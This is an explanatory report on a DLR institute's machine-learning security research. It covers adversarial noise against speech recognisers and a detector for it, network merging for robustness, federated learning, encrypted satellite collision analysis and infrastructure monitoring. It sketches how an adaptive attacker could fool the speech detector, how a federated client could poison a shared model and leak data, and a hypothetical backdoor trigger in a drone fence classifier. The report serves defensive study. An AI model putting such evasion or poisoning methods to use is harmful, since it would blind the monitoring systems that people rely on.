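False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. The three figures are consistent with a test that had equal numbers of clean and attacked transcripts, in which about 6 of every 100 clean ones set off an alarm. Real attacks would be much rarer. If 10 out of 10,000 messages were attacked, the detector would catch about 8 of them and raise about 570 false alarms.

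Ordinary radio noise might add to that number. The detector was trained to separate clean from attacked speech, and the researchers didn't test it on transcripts garbled by static. Ship names, call signs and coordinates may also trigger it.

Reif and colleagues argue that the detector should work even against an attacker who knows about it. Their attack causes errors without controlling which ones, so they think an attacker could hardly steer the transcript towards normal English, but they didn't test this. An attacker could include the detector's output in the search's score, so that the search favours noise whose errors the detector accepts as normal text. The argument is also weaker for Whisper than for Wav2Vec. Wav2Vec spells words letter by letter, while Whisper assembles text from common word parts and so may produce more plausible mistakes. Since attackers have broken many published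 defences by adapting to them, the detector's resistance to such an attacker remains a conjecture.

### Whether the attack was the first of its kind

The researchers describe their attack as, to their knowledge, the first universal black-box attack on speech recognition. Their survey of earlier work mentions others, including AdvDDoS and CommanderUAP, which start from a model whose inner workings the attacker knows. For *AdvDDoS*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2023) created universal noise on local models and used it against six commercial systems and voice assistants without querying them first. With this noise, Tencent's speech service had a word error rate of 83.26%. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) classify both AdvDDoS and their own method, AudioShield, as universal and black-box. They presented AudioShield two months before the DLR study appeared at a workshop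 in Taipei.

Elsewhere in the paper, Reif and colleagues make the narrower claim that no earlier attack was black-box, universal and untargeted at once. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong transcript. This claim is doubtful too. *DUAP* (2026) credits AdvDDoS with untargeted effects on unfamiliar systems, and AudioShield is also untargeted.

The method of finding the noise does seem new. Reif and colleagues evolved a universal pattern from a recogniser's transcripts alone, without needing a model whose workings they could inspect. In their Whisper results, however, noise developed on a different model worked better on average than noise developed on the target. This limits the method's practical advantage, because earlier attacks were already developed on other models.

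### Merging networks to make them less sensitive

Besides adding a detector, which leaves the vulnerable model unchanged, developers can make the model itself less sensitive to small changes in its input. Researchers at the institute's Ulm site found that merging image classifiers had some of this effect. In *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) studied how to combine several trained networks into one by averaging their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Federated learning also combines separately trained models.

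Simple averaging usually fails because the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary. One network's first neuron may respond to edges and its second to colours, while another network has them the other way round. Averaging the two networks position by position then mixes neurons with unrelated functions.

Git Re-Basin, an earlier method by other researchers, reorders the neurons of one network to match the other before averaging. The reordering doesn't change what the network computes. With one hidden layer, a network computes *W*₂*σ*(*W*₁*x*), where *W*₁ and *W*₂ contain the weights and *σ* is a simple function applied to each neuron. For any reordering *P*,

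*W*₂*P*ᵀ*σ*(*PW*₁*x*) = *W*₂*σ*(*W*₁*x*).

Franke and colleagues merged networks in pairs, then merged the results in pairs, so that eight networks became four, then two, then one. The original method for larger groups, MergeMany, moves each network towards the average of all the others, and that average may be a poor network. The researchers trained 1,600 small networks on the CIFAR-10 pictures and merged them in groups of four and eight. Pairwise merging gave more accurate networks than MergeMany, and the advantage was larger for groups of eight.

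To measure robustness, the researchers used two standard white-box evasion attacks. FGSM shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's error, and DeepFool looks for a small change that makes the network assign the picture to another class. They recorded the share of attacked pictures that each network still classified correctly as the attack strength *ε* increased.

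The unmerged networks did better against weak attacks, up to about *ε* = 0.01. Against stronger attacks, the merged networks did better, especially those that combined the most originals. Merging also lowered accuracy on normal pictures.

L2 regularisation, a much simpler method that penalises large weights during training, made networks more robust than merging did over most of the tested range. The most heavily merged networks matched it only under the strongest attacks. Merging is therefore hard to justify purely as a defence, though the added robustness may be a welcome side effect for someone who has to merge networks anyway.

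Franke and colleagues think merging itself acts as a kind of regularisation. The weights became smaller with each round, and so did an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number *L* for which ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *y*‖ for all inputs *x* and *y*. If *L* is small, a small change in the picture can change the network's output scores only slightly. A small *L* alone doesn't make a classifier robust, because halving all the output scores halves *L* but leaves the chosen classes the same, so the network is just as easy to fool. The attack tests are more direct evidence of robustness, but they cover only two attacks on one type of small network.

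The study also contradicts part of the original work on Git Re-Basin, which reported merging two networks without losing accuracy and getting good results with MergeMany. Franke and colleagues could not reproduce either result. They used a public reimplementation that several unaffiliated programmers had tested, so a fault in that code is possible but not the obvious explanation.

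## Secure data systems and infrastructure projects

In 2024, the institute released an open-source software demonstrator for federated learning, in which several parties train one model without sharing their data. Florian Heinrich and Benedikt Franke, who also worked on merging image classifiers, wrote much of the software.

### How several parties train one model

The demonstrator's documentation, DLR's *Architecture*, describes the training cycle:

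1. A user or administrator creates a model on a central server and sets the number of training rounds.
2. Each participating computer, or client, downloads the current global model.
3. Each client trains the model further on its own data and uploads the result, its local model.
4. Once all local models have arrived, the server merges them into a new global model and deletes the old local ones.
5. The new global model goes through a test, the server stores the scores, and the next round begins at step 2.

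The usual way to merge models is to average their weights. If client *k* has *nₖ* of the *n* training examples and its local model has the weights *wₖ*, the new global model has the weights

*w* = Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) *wₖ*.

The institute and the University of Oldenburg are working on practical uses of this method in ColDa, a three-year project on sensitive company data. One application looks for contradictions in regulatory documents while the documents stay with the departments that own them.

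Local models can reveal something about their training data, so the claim in DLR's *Cooperation with the Carl von Ossietzky University, Oldenburg* that sensitive information "always remains protected at its original location" is too strong. In a simple network, the first layer computes *Wx* + *b* from a picture *x*. One training step on that picture changes *W* by −*ηgx*ᵀ and *b* by −*ηg*, where *g* is the error signal and *η* the step size. The server has the model from before and after the step, so it can recover *x* by dividing the change in one row of *W* by the change in the matching entry of *b*. A real client trains on many pictures over many steps, which mixes their effects on the model and usually prevents exact recovery, but some information can still leak.

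Averaging also does little to stop a dishonest client from poisoning the global model. With ten clients of equal size, each contributes a tenth of the average, so a client can push the global model in a chosen direction by an amount *D* by sending a change of 10*D*. The server can limit the size of the changes it accepts, but an attacker can stay below the limit and spread the attack over many rounds.

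Defences against privacy leaks and poisoning in federated learning conflict. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, shows the server only the sum of the local models, so the server can't study an individual model for private data, but it also can't easily check one for poisoning. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, lists six points at which federated learning depends on trust, including the source of each client's data, the weights the clients return and the way the server combines them.

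### What the demonstrator contains

The institute built the software as a proof of concept for Catena-X, a data-sharing network for the car industry. According to DLR's *Federated Learning Demonstrator*, the server offers several merging methods and tools for estimating how uncertain a prediction is. A separate package helps programmers write clients, and DLR published its version 1.0.1 on 18 October 2024. DLR's *Federated Learning Demonstrator MNIST Example* trains a model on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, so it shows how the parts work together without exposing confidential data.

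In the documented design, the server stores each local model in its database until it has merged them, then deletes them. Whoever runs the server can examine the stored models, so participants have to trust the operator. DLR's *Introduction* describes a web dashboard that tracks how much each participant contributes to the training. This might help an administrator notice a strange contribution, but the architecture has no step that checks local models for poisoning. Deleting the models after each merge also removes evidence that an investigator might want later.

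Privacy also depends on how people use the finished model. They can download it and use it without sharing their pictures, or upload a picture to the server to get a prediction. The quick-start instructions set the database password to "example", which is fine for a local trial but not for a network of competing companies.

DLR's publication list also has three papers from 2025 on federated learning. Their titles refer to a comparison of software frameworks, large simulations of text classification, and language models trained without a central server, but not to attacks.

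### Calculating collision risk from secret orbits

When companies share model updates, they still reveal the updates themselves. Encrypted computation protects more because the server never sees readable data. In *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data*, Lage, Hörmann and colleagues (2025) tested it on the non-AI problem of determining whether two satellites in low Earth orbit (LEO) might collide. Two of the four researchers work at the institute and the other two at DLR's site in Oberpfaffenhofen.

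Satellite operators know their own orbits and planned manoeuvres, but many keep them secret for military or commercial reasons. They rely on a US Space Force squadron that tracks more than 40,000 objects and sends collision warnings three times a day. An operator can then recalculate the probability of a collision with precise data for its own satellite, but it has only observations of the other satellite and doesn't know whether that satellite is about to manoeuvre. *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (2025) cites a near-collision in 2021 between China's Tiangong space station and Starlink satellites as an example of the danger.

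Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them:

Enc(*x*) + Enc(*y*) = Enc(*x* + *y*) and Enc(*x*) · Enc(*y*) = Enc(*x* · *y*).

In the proposed system, each pair of operators creates a common public key to encrypt their data. The matching secret key exists only in two parts, one for each operator. A server calculates the collision risk from the encrypted data, and the two operators must cooperate to decrypt the result. Each operator's orbit data stays hidden from the server and the other operator.

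Fast satellites pass each other in seconds, so the calculation treats their paths as straight lines and looks only at the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. If *r* is the sum of the two satellites' radii, and *σₓ* and *σ_z* describe the uncertainty of their positions in that plane, the collision probability is

*P* = 1/(2π*σₓσ_z*) ∬ exp(−½[(*x*/*σₓ*)² + (*z*/*σ_z*)²]) d*x* d*z*,

where the integral covers a circle of radius *r*. Lage and colleagues place the circle at the centre of the uncertainty, as if the forecast had the two satellites meeting head-on. With *r* = 5 metres and uncertainties of 50 and 25 metres, *P* is about 1%.

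A computer approximates the integral by adding up many values of the function inside it. Adding encrypted numbers takes little computation, but each multiplication adds a lot of noise to the encrypted data. Too much noise makes the result unreadable, so the computer has to remove it from time to time in a slow step called bootstrapping. Exponentials take especially long to compute because the computer has to build them from additions and multiplications.

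| Calculation on encrypted data | Time | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 480 values prepared in advance | 0.16 s | 0.00000076% |
| The same addition, with the settings that live calculation needs | 213 s | not given |
| Calculating one value live, least detailed approximation | 364 s | 53.5% |
| One value, second approximation | 449 s | 0.00076% |
| One value, third approximation | 651 s | 0.000087% |
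| One value, most detailed approximation | 2,439 s | 0.0088% |

The error, about 0.000001%, is as small as that of the unencrypted method in use today. The time of 0.16 seconds looks practical, but it covers only the final addition. The researchers assumed that someone had already prepared a table of encrypted values for the right uncertainties and that the server could find it. Finding it requires comparing encrypted numbers. Other methods can do this, but the study did not include them. If no table matches the true uncertainties, using the nearest one adds further error.

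Live calculation would avoid the tables but is far too slow. Calculating 480 values one after another, at 449 seconds each, would take about two and a half days. The encryption method can process many values in parallel, which would save time but add error. The most detailed approximation was less accurate than the two before it, probably because the encrypted arithmetic is approximate and each extra step adds a small error.

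Some of the encrypted computation looks avoidable. Lage and colleagues calculated cosines under encryption, but the angles are fixed points on a grid and contain no information about the satellites, so a program could calculate their cosines without encryption. The exponential would still require slow encrypted arithmetic. They conclude that their implementation can't yet meet all the requirements at once, but expect faster encryption methods to change that.

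### Recording where data came from

Encrypting orbit data keeps them confidential but does not show that they are genuine. To judge that, a recipient needs to know the data's provenance, meaning who produced them and what has happened to them since. In *A Provenance Chain for Decentralized Data Ecosystems in Space Missions*, Reif, Hanke and colleagues (2026) propose a log for space missions that partners can add to, but in which nobody can change old entries unnoticed. They presented the paper in Orlando in January 2026. DLR's database restricts the full text to DLR staff, and the public abstract outlines the design but gives no measurements.

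Blockchains solve a similar problem by having many computers agree on each new entry, which requires a steady connection. A spacecraft may be out of contact for hours and has little spare computing power. The new chain is sequential and doesn't require this agreement. According to the abstract, it still guarantees that data are unaltered, that they come from their stated author and that the author can't later deny writing them.

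Chains of this kind usually rest on a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change at all. Entry *i* contains a fingerprint

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *dᵢ*, *mᵢ*),

where *dᵢ* is the data, *mᵢ* records who did what to them, and *hᵢ*₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous entry. The author signs the result. Anyone who later alters an old picture also changes its fingerprint, which then no longer fits the rest of the chain.

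This would catch an attacker who poisons training pictures in storage, but not a supplier who hides a trigger in the pictures before signing them, because the chain would then record the poisoned version. Once developers discover the poison, the chain could still help them trace it to its source, find every data set that contains it and retrain the affected models. A full record would also show which program shrank the pictures and by what method, so a developer could see whether the institute's image-scaling attack was possible.

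### AI in power-grid control

The institute's infrastructure projects aim both to secure AI systems so that attackers can't mislead them and to protect infrastructure by using AI to check it for damage, faults or intruders.

KI-NLT (artificial intelligence in grid control technology) mainly addressed the first task. It ran from January to December 2025 with funding from DLR's transport programme. Solar panels, wind turbines, heat pumps and electric cars make the state of a power grid harder to predict, so operators are collecting more measurements and may use machine learning to evaluate them. DLR's *Artificial intelligence for the safe and secure control of critical power grids* warns that a manipulated or faulty AI system could shut down generators or whole areas of the grid. The institute was to develop standards for data quality and ways to recognise malfunctions and tampering early.

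DLR's *Energy Systems Technology* describes two applications at the partner institute, the DLR Institute of Networked Energy Systems. One controls home batteries using solar forecasts from a network of cloud cameras. The other detects islanding, when part of the grid loses its connection to the upstream grid but stays live because local generation matches consumption. Islanding can endanger repair crews who assume that a line is dead. Data quality also matters for security here, since someone who falsified the right measurements might hide an island or make a normal grid look like one.

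The project's published result, *Machine Learning for Power Grid Control* (Gräser, Ramírez-Agudelo and Karl, 2026), is a three-page contribution to a conference in Delft in March 2026. It presents a framework for identifying where in a model's life cycle better data would make the model more reliable. The abstract reports no test with manipulated measurements, so the framework addresses the data-quality part of the task more clearly than the tampering part.

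Others are working on how to test such software. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026) proposes common tests that suppliers and users can both use, and applies them to forecasts of grid congestion. It cites possible requirements under the EU's AI Act as one reason for the tests.

Another DLR project, ReESy, studies energy systems under extreme conditions such as war, sabotage and severe weather. According to DLR's *Resilient energy systems to safeguard supply*, the institute is responsible for analysing cyberattacks, with examples including offshore wind farms and electric cars that feed power back into the grid. The institute will also add realistic errors to simulated data and measure how they affect the analysis and the stability of the grid, much like its experiments with noisy pictures. The description gives no dates or results.

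### Drones that watch ports, railways and airports

IntelPlaMo runs from January 2026 to December 2028 and uses AI to help protect infrastructure. Drones and ground sensors will look for damage to tracks, fences and runways, AI will evaluate their data, and people in a digital control centre will decide what to do. DLR's *AI-powered condition monitoring for critical infrastructure* criticises current systems for relying on fixed sensors and for protecting their AI components poorly against cyberattacks. DLR's *Protecting and monitoring critical infrastructure* also identifies insecure connections between sensors as a weakness.

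An AI system that monitors infrastructure is only useful if attackers can't fool it. Suppose a drone regularly photographs an airport fence and a classifier labels each picture "intact" or "damaged". In an evasion attack, an intruder who cuts the fence could hang a printed pattern beside the hole that makes the classifier label the picture "intact". An intruder with access to the training data could instead plant a backdoor beforehand, so that the classifier labels any damaged fence with a yellow cloth on it "intact". In both cases the control room would get no alarm, and if the airport had cut its patrols because of the drones, it would be less safe than before.

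Ordinary accuracy tests would not rule this out, since the institute's poisoned traffic-sign network still classified clean signs almost perfectly. The institute's tasks in IntelPlaMo are therefore to monitor the AI's decisions continuously, write software that detects attacks, and draw up a security case. A security case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is secure enough for a particular use. For the fence, it would have to cover which attacks the designers considered, how they tested against each, and what happens if one succeeds.

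The control centre will also show operators how reliable each AI assessment is. This helps against an attack only if the reliability figure falls when the attack succeeds, and an attacker may be able to cause wrong answers that still get a high figure. A drone system that took 5,000 pictures a day would also raise about 300 false alarms a day if it had the same false alarm rate as the institute's detector for manipulated speech, and operators would soon stop checking.

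DLR's Institute of Data Science, one of the partners, will look for changes at a site by comparing three-dimensional models built from overlapping photographs. It will also continuously check the software platform for security threats. The partners plan to test their methods first in a simulation of the port railway in Braunschweig, then in a live demonstration at Magdeburg-Cochstedt Airport in summer 2028. IntelPlaMo does not appear in any title in the institute's publication list of 10 April 2026, when the project was three months old.

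The Braunschweig simulation uses a digital twin of the railway. According to euro security, a digital twin, unlike a classic simulation model, can be kept up to date with sensor data throughout the life of a facility. If sensors on a railway bridge measure a different vibration from the one the twin predicts, the bridge may be damaged. Operators can also test a response on the twin before using it on the real railway.

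In *Safeguarding Critical Infrastructures with Digital Twins and AI* (2024), Tundis and Ramírez-Agudelo proposed combining digital twins with AI. Tundis works at DLR's Institute for the Protection of Terrestrial Infrastructures. According to the abstract, the paper is a white paper that discusses the strengths and limits of twins and AI separately, then how combining them might protect infrastructure better, so it argues for the approach but does not test it. The combination also keeps a weakness that twins and AI share. An attacker who controls the sensors can feed both the same false data, and their results will then agree.

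### Robots that recover from an attack

IntelPlaMo focuses on detecting attacks. C-RESIST, a junior research group at the institute, also studies how systems recover from them. The group works on transport robots, which become more attractive targets as they grow more autonomous and exchange more data. DLR's *Thinking about cyber resilience from the outset* names two applications: a fleet of robots that delivers parcels in road traffic under human direction, and a system for rescuing people in crisis areas.

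The group plans to develop a method that covers prevention, detection, damage limitation and recovery, from a robot's design to its decommissioning. It will test the method in simulation, then in virtual reality and finally in a mixed environment where real people, robots and vehicles interact with virtual ones.

Resilience needs a different measure from an attack success rate, such as the total service lost between the attack and full recovery. If an attack stops all 20 robots in a delivery fleet for three hours, the fleet loses 60 robot-hours. If the operator isolates the five infected robots and restores them within an hour, the fleet loses at most five robot-hours, even though the attacker broke in both times. DLR's description doesn't include the measures that C-RESIST will use.

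It does name three EU laws that the group intends to take into account:

- The NIS-2 Directive requires many operators in sectors such as transport and energy to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents.
- The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital parts, including updates after the sale.
- The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and explicitly mentions data poisoning and manipulated inputs.

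A parcel robot could fall under all three, which would place duties on the fleet operator, the robot's manufacturer and the provider of its AI. Whether the AI counts as high-risk would depend on what it does.

The description gives no dates or results. DLR advertised a two-year post on cyber-resilient robots for May 2026. The advertisement doesn't mention the C-RESIST group, but the post probably belongs to it because it covers the same tasks in the same department. If so, the work was still at an early stage in 2026.

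### Face recognition, driving and digital evidence

The institute also has two security projects with Albstadt-Sigmaringen University of Applied Sciences. In one of them, Rob AI, researchers are studying how attackers can steal or manipulate training data and models, especially in face recognition and autonomous driving. According to DLR's *Cooperation with the Albstadt-Sigmaringen University of Applied Sciences*, they plan to develop countermeasures, test them in AI systems spread over several computers and build a demonstrator of the attacks and defences. Theft would be a new subject for the institute, whose two published attack studies are about causing errors.

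For-KI is about AI in digital forensics, for example software that helps investigators search seized devices for evidence. A court has to be able to follow how such software reached its result, and a suspect might have manipulated a file to mislead the software. DLR researchers will first study where AI fits into established forensic procedures and what quality and traceability it needs, then build an example application and look for ways to recognise manipulated inputs. They intend to use the results in DiVe, a project on digital trust infrastructures. DLR gives no dates or results for Rob AI or For-KI.
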